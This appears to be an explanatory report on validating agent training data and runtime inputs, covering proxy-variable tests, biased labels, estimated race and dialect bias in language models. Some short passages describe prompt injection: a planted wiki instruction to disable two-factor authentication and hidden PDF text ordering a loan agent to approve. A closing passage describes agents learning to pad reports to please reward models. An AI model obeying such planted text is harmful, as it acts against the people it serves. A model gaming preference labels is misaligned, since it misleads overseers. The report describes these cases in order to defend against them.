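# Validating the data that AI agents learn from and read: proxy variables, inconsistent labels and external inputs

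## What data an agent learns from and reads, and what can be checked

In an AI agent, a language model (a program that produces text) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, for example to search the web, run code, open files or send messages. Training data shapes the model before anyone uses it, while runtime inputs, such as web pages and documents, reach it as it works. A fault in either can lead to the same bad outcome. For example, a lender's agent might refuse a creditworthy applicant because its training data records loan officers refusing people like her, or because a web page it read confused her with someone else.

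Validation determines whether a piece of data is allowed to influence a model, and for what purpose. What it can achieve depends on the stage at which the data reaches the agent.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, classes a system without this loop as only a prompt or a workflow. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness.

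Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model requested a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
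4. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again. The turn ends when the model writes to the user instead of calling a tool.

A model's context is the text it is given at each step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a tool result stays in the context once the harness has appended it. A false figure that enters at the third tool call is still there at the thirtieth, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in one turn. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far, which probably makes it harder to trace a claim back to the page it came from.

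The full record of a run, with the task, the model's steps, the tool calls and their results, is a trajectory.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to screen personal loan applications. It further trains a general-purpose language model on 40,000 past applications, each with the loan officer's decision. For each new application, the agent reads the payslips and bank statements, looks up the employer on the web, consults its own notes on earlier cases and recommends approval, refusal or human review.

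### What the model learns from

The bank's 40,000 records are a small addition to a much larger body of training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The sources include public web crawls, Anthropic's own crawler, licensed datasets, physical texts, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and text written by other models.

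A model then learns to act from smaller collections of data. Demonstrations are trajectories of tasks done well, which the model learns to imitate. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,395 of them, with about six tool calls each. Training on these alone raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents in retail and telecoms. The bank's records are crude demonstrations, since they contain the documents and the decision but none of the steps between them.

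Preference labels record which of two responses is better. A person often makes that choice, but Yuan and colleagues got their labels by experiment. They stopped the agent partway through a task, had it try several next actions from the same saved state, and ran each attempt to the end. When one attempt passed an automatic check and another failed, they labelled the action that led to the pass as better. Using only 1,150 such pairs raised the score to 88.2.

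Other training data consists of tasks with automatic tests that score each attempt. *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on an open dataset of 258,000 attempts at 51,000 software issues, in which 155,000 attempts passed their tests and 103,000 failed. Each issue has about five attempts on average, so one faulty test can mislabel several of them.

Language models generated the trajectories in both of these collections. Van Duijn and colleagues expect this to become more common, because developers have already used almost the entire internet for training and agents produce new data whenever they act.

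### What the agent reads while it works

A runtime input is any data that enters the context during a run and that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists tool results, search results and documents as such inputs, including documents the user shares. Messages from other agents are also runtime inputs, including reports from subagents that the model itself started.

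Memory is easy to overlook as an input because the agent wrote it. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent puts the current observation and any relevant memory into a prompt, acts, and then saves the observation, its reasoning, the action and the result. The agent can therefore save a mistake in one run and treat it as fact in a later one. The list of available tools can change too, and Bolin mentions that outside tool servers may alter what they offer in the middle of a conversation.

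The loan agent reads all of these: tool results from its statement reader, the employer's web page, payslips as documents, notes on earlier cases as memory, and messages from a separate fraud-detection agent.

### Five questions

This report separates five questions about data: whether it is well formed (form), whether it is true (truth), where it came from (provenance), whether it carries a bias (bias) and whether it is allowed to direct the agent (authority). People tend to combine these under words like "clean" or "trusted", which is a mistake because data can pass any one of them and fail the rest.

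Form is the easiest thing to check, because a program can do it. The check is useful because raw trajectories, even from strong models, frequently contain malformed tool calls and calls to tools that do not exist, as *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model whose developers drop trajectories in which an argument is invalid or an action has no matching result. But well-formed data can still be faulty. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined practice websites that language models had generated for training agents, and an agent could complete only 48.6% of the raw tasks. Rule-based checks removed simple structural errors but missed workflow faults that made tasks impossible. Agents that trained on the raw sites learned poorly, because faults in the websites caused many of their failures.

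Checking whether an item is true requires comparing it with something outside the item. Every field on a payslip can parse correctly even if nobody ever paid the salary it lists. Yuan and colleagues could compare outcomes directly for part of their data. They let an agent explore a system, recorded the end state and wrote a task to match. They then reset the system and accepted a new run only if it reached the same state. The bank can't make this kind of comparison for a refused loan, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

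Content can be dangerous even when it comes from the correct source. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. The address is correct, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the agent to stop and ask the user. Conversely, an anonymous page may be accurate.

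Bias is the hardest to define because it has no meaning until someone picks a reference. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that what looks biased in one setting may be intended in another. If all 40,000 of the bank's records correctly report what the officer decided, but officers refused people from one district more often than their repayment record justified, the data is accurate as a history of the bank's decisions but skewed as a guide to who repays a loan. The district may also be a proxy for ethnicity, even though no column records ethnicity. Statistical proxy tests look for this sort of link.

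A source can be reliable without having the authority to instruct an agent. Anthropic says a model may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool more than a poor website, but should treat instructions in either one's output as information, not commands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts a ranking of sources, called the chain of command, at the core of the company's rulebook. OpenAI's root rules rank highest, followed by system, developer and user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Both companies are describing intended behaviour. A model can still obey instructions placed in a document, an attack known as prompt injection, so defences against it need separate evidence that they work.

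In the loan case, each question arises in both streams:

| Question | In the 40,000 past decisions | In the inputs for one application |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Some rows have the income in the wrong column | The scan of a payslip yields no readable salary |
| Truth | A clerk entered an approval as a refusal | The payslip states a salary that nobody paid |
| Provenance | Nobody knows which branch supplied a batch of records | The employer's website went online last week |
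| Bias | Officers refused one district too often | A web search finds little about recent immigrants, and the agent treats the gap as a risk |
| Authority | Decisions by a trainee with no power to lend sit among the rest | Hidden text in a PDF orders the agent to approve |

The two entries for authority differ because a model at work can, at least in principle, read an instruction and decline to follow it. A model training on demonstrations cannot decline, so it imitates the trainee along with everyone else. Developers can only choose which parts of a record it learns to imitate. Yuan and colleagues, for example, let their model see tool results during training but did not train it to reproduce them.

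### Measuring a check's mistakes

Any check can produce false positives, which are harmless items it flags, and false negatives, which are bad items it lets through.

Say the bank has a forgery detector that gives each payslip a score between 0 and 1. Two forged payslips score 0.9 and 0.4. Three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the bank flags everything above 0.5, it catches one forgery and misses the other, a false negative rate of one in two. It also flags one of the three honest applicants, a false positive rate of one in three. With a threshold of 0.7, it would flag no honest applicants but still miss the forgery at 0.4. With a threshold of 0.35, it would catch both forgeries but still flag the honest applicant at 0.6.

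AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. Pairing each forged payslip with each genuine one gives six pairs. The forged payslip has the higher score in five of them (in the other, it scores 0.4 and the genuine one 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guessed at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

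When bad items are rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. For example, if a detector checks 1,000 genuine payslips and 10 forged ones, catches 9 of the forgeries and has a false positive rate of 5%, it raises 59 alarms, and 50 of them are for genuine payslips.

Maghool and Ceravolo add two warnings about scores of this kind. AUC is calculated as if the labels were correct, so if the bank's fraud team missed some forgeries in the test set, a detector is scored lower for catching them. Averages can also hide differences between subgroups. That 5% could be 2% among 900 applicants with standard payslips and 32% among 100 with foreign ones.

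### Weeks for one stream, an instant for the other

People who audit training data can take weeks, and they can look at the whole set. They can search the bank's records for near-identical applications with opposite decisions, send a sample to a second officer, or correct the data and train again. They also lose little by discarding examples. *SWE-Critix* discarded 16% of its trajectories because they were too long or lacked a submitted solution. In very large sets, though, only automatic filters can check everything, and people check samples. The demonstrations in *Davinci-Tool* come to roughly 400 million tokens, and the text used to train Claude Opus 5 is at least 25,000 times larger.

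A runtime check examines a single item and must accept or reject it immediately, while the applicant waits. If it rejects her payslip, her application stalls. If it accepts a bad one, the agent may do something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a file, to use OpenAI's examples. False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each harmless item has a 5% chance of being flagged and errors are independent, a run that reads six harmless items has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run that reads a hundred is almost certain to have one. An error rate that is acceptable in an audit may therefore make an agent unusable.

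A flaw in the training data can also affect every application the agent screens, whereas a forged payslip normally affects one decision. It affects later decisions too if the agent copies the false salary into its notes, or if the bank adds this year's decisions to next year's training set.

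## Finding features that stand in for protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that decisions may not lawfully or fairly be based on. A proxy variable is a feature that lets a model infer a protected attribute, alone or together with other features. Because of proxy variables, deleting a protected attribute's column may not keep it out of the model. The bank in the loan example has no ethnicity column, but a model may still be able to infer ethnicity from the district, employer and occupation.

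### Why deleting the column is not enough

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loan data that doesn't record skin colour. It draws on Barocas and Selbst, who use the term "redundant encodings" for the problem that other columns already contain information about group membership. Many of those columns are also relevant to the decision, so deleting them would remove useful information. An applicant's occupation may be a clue to her sex, for example, but it also affects how steady her income is.

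Columns can also reveal more together than any does alone. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) give an example from the German Credit dataset, a collection of bank loan applications. In their version of the data, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so "single" and "car" together identify a man. For one man whom the classifier rated a good risk, they compute a minimal set of his features that guarantees this rating. The set leaves out gender but includes marital status and loan purpose, so in this data it fits only men. A larger dataset would probably include a single woman borrowing to buy a car, but a model trained on this one could still learn the pattern.

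### Testing all the features together

The most direct test is to try to recover the attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, do it as follows:

1. Take the protected attribute out of the features and use it as the label.
2. Train a classifier to predict it from all the remaining features.
3. Measure the classifier's AUC on records it did not train on. They call the result sAUC.

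An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ceccon and colleagues found AUCs from 0.68 to above 0.99 in well-known datasets, so strong proxies are common.

The test requires knowing the attribute for at least a sample of people, and getting that data is often the hardest part. The test shows that a model could reconstruct the attribute, but doesn't show that the model does so when making decisions. A weak classifier may also miss a link that a stronger model would use. A high sAUC doesn't identify the responsible feature, so auditors usually also test features one at a time.

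### Why averages miss small groups

Correlation and mutual information are two common measures for a single feature. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about group membership. Both are averages over everyone in the data.

Suppose that 2,000 out of 10,000 people belong to a group. One employer in the data has 100 workers, 85 of whom are members. Anyone who sees that employer on a form can guess that the person is a member and be right 85% of the time. But the correlation between working there and being a member is only 0.16, and knowing who works there removes about 2% of the uncertainty about membership across the whole population. The AUC is about 0.52, barely above chance. All three figures are low because 1,915 of the 2,000 members work elsewhere.

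A flexible model can still learn a separate rule for those 100 people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) therefore proposes looking at the most revealing part of a feature instead of its average. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The paper concerns disparate treatment, the US legal term for using a protected attribute or a proxy for it to make decisions. Disparate impact, by contrast, means unequal outcomes from a rule that looks neutral.

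The distributional proxy test has four steps:

1. Pick one group and find its base rate π, its share of all the records.
2. Split the feature into regions. For a categorical feature, each value is a region. For a numeric one, a region might be the tenth of applicants with the lowest incomes.
3. Calculate the group's share in each region and take the highest.
4. Flag the feature if that share is at least T = Bπ/(1−π+Bπ), where B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires.

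B is a Bayes factor, the number of times more common a region is among members than among non-members. In the example, π is 0.2, so the odds that a random person is a member are 1 to 4. A Bayes factor of 19 raises these odds to 19 to 4, a share of 19/23, which gives T = 0.826. The test flags the employer because its share of 0.85, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 23, is above T.

Sharma fixes B instead of the share because a fixed share would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. If the auditor always required 95%, a group that makes up half the population would need evidence of strength 19. A group that makes up 3% would need about 614, and one that makes up 80% would need only 4.75. Proxies for small minorities would almost never be flagged.

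However, a sample of 100 is small, and the highest of many noisy shares tends to be too high. Sharma recommends comparing T with a cautious lower estimate instead of the raw share. For 85 members out of 100, the suggested 5% lower bound is about 0.78, so this stricter test doesn't flag the employer. It would do so only if at least 89 of the 100 were members. Smaller regions find smaller pockets of members but raise more false alarms.

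Sharma tried the test on artificial data with 10,000 records and a base rate of 0.2. These are the average results for three features whose most revealing region had a true strength of 40, about twice the required 19:

| Feature | Sharma's statistic (T = 0.826) | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
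| Members cluster in one middle tenth | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Members share a value that 1% of people hold | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

Only Sharma's statistic is similar for all three features. The features were built to contain the kind of pocket the test is meant to detect, so this result mainly confirms that the test works as designed. The test is also less sensitive near the threshold. At a true strength of exactly 19, the three averages were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all too low to flag.

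In Adult, a dataset of US census records from 1994, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female, as it should. It also flagged work as a private household servant as a proxy for female, because 94% of the 242 people with that job were women, even though the mutual information for that job was only 0.004. Mutual information ranked "born in the United States" above "born in the Philippines" as a proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander, although only 1% of the US-born people in the dataset belonged to that group, compared with 95% of those born in the Philippines.

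A test that adjusts for the base rate can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the protected group. The test marked birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other race", although only 20% of the people born there were in it, because that is 25 times the category's 0.8% share of the data. The choice of B determines whether such a weak predictor counts as a proxy, which is a policy question. Sharma suggests setting B by reference to features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. That would make past practice the standard for what counts as suspicious, which seems hard to justify if that practice is itself in dispute.

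### Removing a proxy or adjusting it

Lenders typically drop a feature once they decide it is a proxy. Sharma instead proposes changing its values. A second model, the adjuster, uses an applicant's other features to calculate a correction to add to the flagged feature. Training rewards corrections that lower the group's highest share in any region, and penalises large corrections. The adjuster needs the protected attribute only during training.

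On artificial data, adjustment brought every flagged feature below the threshold. When a feature strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting it kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removing it would have lost. Adding random noise also weakened the proxy, but destroyed much more of the useful signal than adjustment did.

The test on real data, from the Californian census, used a much lower threshold. At B = 3, Sharma flagged low education as a proxy for "some other race" because the group's share among people without a high-school diploma was at least 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28. At B = 19, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and there would have been nothing to adjust. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. One setting of the adjuster cut the group's share to 0.16 and kept about three quarters of the AUC lost by removing education.

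A more basic problem is that the correction is a fixed function of the other features, which the final model also sees. A flexible enough model could learn the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. In principle, adjustment therefore leaves the features' joint information about the group unchanged, and an ideal classifier would get the same sAUC as before. This may partly explain why so much accuracy remains. Sharma says that the method addresses what a single feature reveals, and that several features can each pass the test yet reveal the group together. It is also unsettled whether US law allows this use of demographic data.

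Another option is to leave the features alone and check each decision. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a tool that takes a list of protected attributes and proxies, sets them to the values of the advantaged group and scores the candidate again. If the decision changes, it goes to a human reviewer. On the Adult data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest priority found 55% of the people whom the listed features had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose decisions by group membership. But "harmed" here means that the same rescoring changed the result, so the test can't detect harm from a proxy that nobody listed. Correcting the flagged decisions reduced the disparity between groups but didn't remove it, because features that Barach classed as merit still correlated with the protected ones.

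### Proxies do most damage when the labels are biased

A proxy gives a model the means to treat a group differently, but it also needs a reason to do so, and biased labels can supply one. Ceccon and colleagues tested how the two interact, using eight pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute:

- Adult, where the model predicts high income, once with gender and once with marital status as the attribute
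- Compas, on whether criminal defendants reoffend, with race
- Crime, on violent crime rates in US communities, with race
- Folktables, on employment in a newer census survey, with race
- German, on credit risk, with age
- NIH, on disease in chest X-rays, with gender
- Fitzpatrick17k, on tumours in photographs of skin, with skin type

The researchers added label bias and underrepresentation to the training data and left the test data unchanged. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. To create underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the group's records. They ran every experiment ten times.

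Their main measure is the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label whom the model also classifies favourably, such as the share of good borrowers it would approve.

| Dataset and attribute | sAUC | Gap, original data | Gap, 20% of labels flipped | Gap, all flipped | Gap, group left out |
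|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Compas, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
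| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Underrepresentation mattered less than people usually assume. Deleting 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Deleting the whole group clearly widened the gap for Adult with gender and for NIH, but narrowed it for Adult with marital status. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups may be more useful for testing than for training.

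Flipped labels did much more damage, and the four pairs with the strongest proxies had the widest gaps. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, because the eight pairs differ in many other ways. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the strongest proxies from Adult and Folktables one at a time. As sAUC fell, the gap grew more slowly with increasing label bias.

The true positive rates for each group suggest why. In the chest X-ray data, where a model can almost always tell women from men, flipping all of the women's positive labels cut their rate from 0.44 to 0.03, while the men's rate rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.52. The model had learned to miss disease in women only. In Compas, the proxies are too weak for the model to separate the groups well, so its predictions became harsher for nearly everyone. The rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for African-American defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22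 for white defendants.

The Compas gap narrowed from 0.17 to 0.15, which looks like a slight improvement, but the model became far worse for both groups. When labels are biased, removing proxies may partly just spread the harm across groups. If the bank removes its proxies and the gap narrows, it should therefore check each group's rate before concluding that anyone is better off.

#### Is it better to leave a group out?

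Ceccon and colleagues conclude from these experiments that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training than to include it. In six of the eight pairs, the gap was smaller with the group left out than with the group included and 20% of its favourable labels flipped.

Most of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The difference was −0.11 for Crime and −0.09 for German, each with a standard deviation of 0.17, and −0.01 for both Folktables and Adult with gender. Only the difference for Adult with marital status, −0.13, is clearly larger than its standard deviation, 0.06. Leaving the group out improved that gap by 0.07 even when no labels were flipped, so biased labels explain only about half of the effect. Some of the other differences may be real, since an average over ten runs is more certain than any single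 run, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

The disadvantaged group's own true positive rate supports the claim somewhat better. For Compas, the rate was 0.72 with the group left out and 0.55 with biased labels, a clear difference that the gap doesn't show. For Adult with marital status, the rates were 0.37 and 0.22. For Folktables, NIH and Adult with gender, they were almost the same either way. So leaving a group out can be better than including it with bad labels, but this is far from a general rule. Where possible, fixing the labels is the better option.

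#### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues combine three measurements into a Data Bias Profile. The first is sAUC, and the second is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. The third is a warning sign for label bias. To calculate it, they train an ordinary model and compare how well it separates favourable from unfavourable cases, using AUC within each group and across groups. The cross-group AUCs measure how often the model ranks an advantaged person with a good label above a disadvantaged person with a bad one, and the same with the groups swapped. Biased labels should make favourable and unfavourable cases harder to separate within the disadvantaged group.

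The profile can help an auditor choose a remedy. For Adult with marital status, it showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness. For Folktables, it showed little of either, and removing a proxy made little difference. The label-bias measure is less dependable than the others. On Compas, it barely changed as Ceccon and colleagues flipped more labels, and it can't distinguish biased labels from a real difference between groups. They give no thresholds, so the profile is more useful for comparing datasets than for passing or failing one.

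### When the protected attribute is itself a guess

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders often don't know applicants' race, because the law generally bars them from collecting it for loans other than mortgages, so they estimate it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each race. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that race's population living in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents, the method gives a 75% chance that a person there with that surname is Black. A newer version also uses first names.

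Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the newer version against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They gave each voter the most likely label. About 74% of the voters labelled Black were Black, but the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and 32% as white.

Errors like these make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. If some of the people labelled Black are white, the average for the "Black" group moves towards the white average. Xin and colleagues measured this effect in car insurance prices. Using reported race, they found that Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71.

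But the gap they measured with estimated race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The errors weren't random, because the method relies on location. It is more likely to label people Black in areas where many Black people live, and insurance prices also vary by area. For Asian voters, the measured gap was smaller than the true one, at $1.77 instead of $2.04. An auditor who sees only estimated race can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. The size of the effect may be particular to this study, because Xin and colleagues didn't have individual prices. They gave each voter the average price for a standard driver of that age and sex in that postal area, which ties price closely to location.

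Using estimated race also weakens Sharma's test. Suppose an estimator gives every true member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With a base rate of one half and B = 19, the threshold is 0.95, so the test misses the proxy. Sharma's solution is to lower the threshold to 0.86. This works only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature under test. It fails for postal codes, one of the first features a lender would want to check, when the estimate relies on location.

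Turning probabilities into firm labels causes some of the damage. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows that using the probabilities directly avoids the shrinkage. In one simulation, firm labels gave confidence intervals that were 39% too narrow and contained the true value only 1% of the time. Kurbucz also cites Dong and colleagues, who studied a commercial voter file that undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 percentage points. They attributed 11.9 of those points to firm labels.

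Keeping the probabilities is an easy improvement, but it assumes that they are accurate within each kind of applicant and that they carry no information about the outcome beyond group membership and the factors the analyst controls for. The insurance results suggest that the second assumption often fails if the analyst doesn't account for location. Xin and colleagues point to a different solution, in which a trusted third party holds data on people's self-reported race and runs the audit without showing that data to the company.

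### Dialect and other proxies in free text

A loan agent reads letters and emails as well as columns of data, and the way people write can reveal protected attributes such as race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in Standard American English and in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. They asked the models about the writers without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, and the dialect affected their decisions about people.

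When the researchers mentioned race openly, the same models were comparatively positive about African Americans. According to the research review in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on human feedback. An audit that only changes "white" to "Black" in a prompt could therefore have missed the problem.

*Dialect vs Demographics* also traces part of the problem to training data. It reports that quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, also tend to score text in this dialect lower than other text. A filter meant to remove badly written pages can therefore screen out text by dialect, a proxy for race, before any bank uses the model.

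A later paper, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), used 2,019 pairs of tweets that express the same thing in the two dialects. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was much larger when a model rated both tweets side by side than when it rated them separately. If an agent ranks applicants, testing it on one applicant at a time would therefore understate its bias. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, whereas in the earlier work, open mentions of race produced more positive answers.

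Kondapally and colleagues then trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it rated tweets side by side. All three models date from 2024, so the results don't show how large the effect is in the strongest current models.

Deleting a column doesn't help when the proxy is in the wording of the text. Sharma proposes running a classifier on incoming text to estimate the probability that the writer belongs to a protected group. If the text were too revealing, a second system would remove explicit references to the group or rewrite the text in standard English, and the language model would see only the new version. Companies already run classifiers on incoming text to catch attempts to misuse their models, so the infrastructure exists. Sharma offers this as a direction for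 research and has not tested it.

Testing the letters would be harder than testing a column. In the earlier example, an auditor could count the employer's 100 workers, but each letter is unique, so the classifier has to generalise from other people's writing. The agent also reads many documents in a single run, and a name on a payslip, a district on a bank statement and a phrase in an email may together reveal a protected attribute that none of them reveals alone. The agent needs some of this information, because it can't check that a payslip belongs to the applicant without reading the name. The bank could have a separate program match the names and pass on only the result, but that wouldn't help with the letters.

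Rewriting a letter into Standard American English could also change its meaning. Sharma notes that researchers have not extensively evaluated whether such rewriting preserves meaning. If an applicant writes to explain a missed payment, a slight change in what she appears to say could lead the lender to deny her the loan.

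## Finding labels that measure the wrong thing

The bank's 40,000 past decisions show what loan officers chose, not who would repay, even if clerks recorded every decision correctly. The officer's decision is a proxy target, which differs from a proxy variable in that it is a label rather than an input. Because a proxy target is easy to record, developers use it in place of what the model should predict.

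To find a proxy target, an auditor needs to compare the labels with a second measure that is closer to the real target. Checking the labels for mistakes won't expose the proxy, because every label may record it correctly.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known audit of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to select patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

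The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much the patient's care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme. For scores above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

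The audit went as follows:

1. Collect the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.
2. Measure each patient's health separately, by counting active chronic conditions and by looking at blood pressure and laboratory results.
3. Compare Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score reflected need equally well for both groups, they should be equally ill on average.
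4. Make the same comparison for cost.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in mortality.

Costs, however, were nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The tool was therefore doing what its developers had trained it to do. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

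To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

#### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. They looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

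| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have missed the importance of that choice, because all three models did reasonably well at finding both expensive and ill patients. Even with the best label, the Black share was well below the simulation's 46.5%, presumably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict.

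Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band, 26.9% would have been Black.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With the same inputs and training process, a new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer had not yet added the change to its product when the paper came out.

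#### Work on these tools since

The choice of inputs also matters when the label is a proxy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case to study which risk factors such a tool should use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the example of a stroke risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no bearing on stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. When the label is cost, inputs like these can improve a model's predictions of cost while making its predictions of need worse.

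Routine checks have lagged behind the use of algorithms. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found no agreed quantitative method for assessing whether deployed models will worsen health disparities. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business.

### Preferences as a stand-in for quality

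Language models also learn from proxy targets. Developers want good answers, but they usually have only preference labels from people or other models. They train a reward model to predict these labels, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs of answers.

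Say the bank asks its staff to pick the better of two draft recommendations from the loan agent. If tired staff tend to pick the longer draft because it looks thorough, the agent may learn to pad its reports. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

#### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

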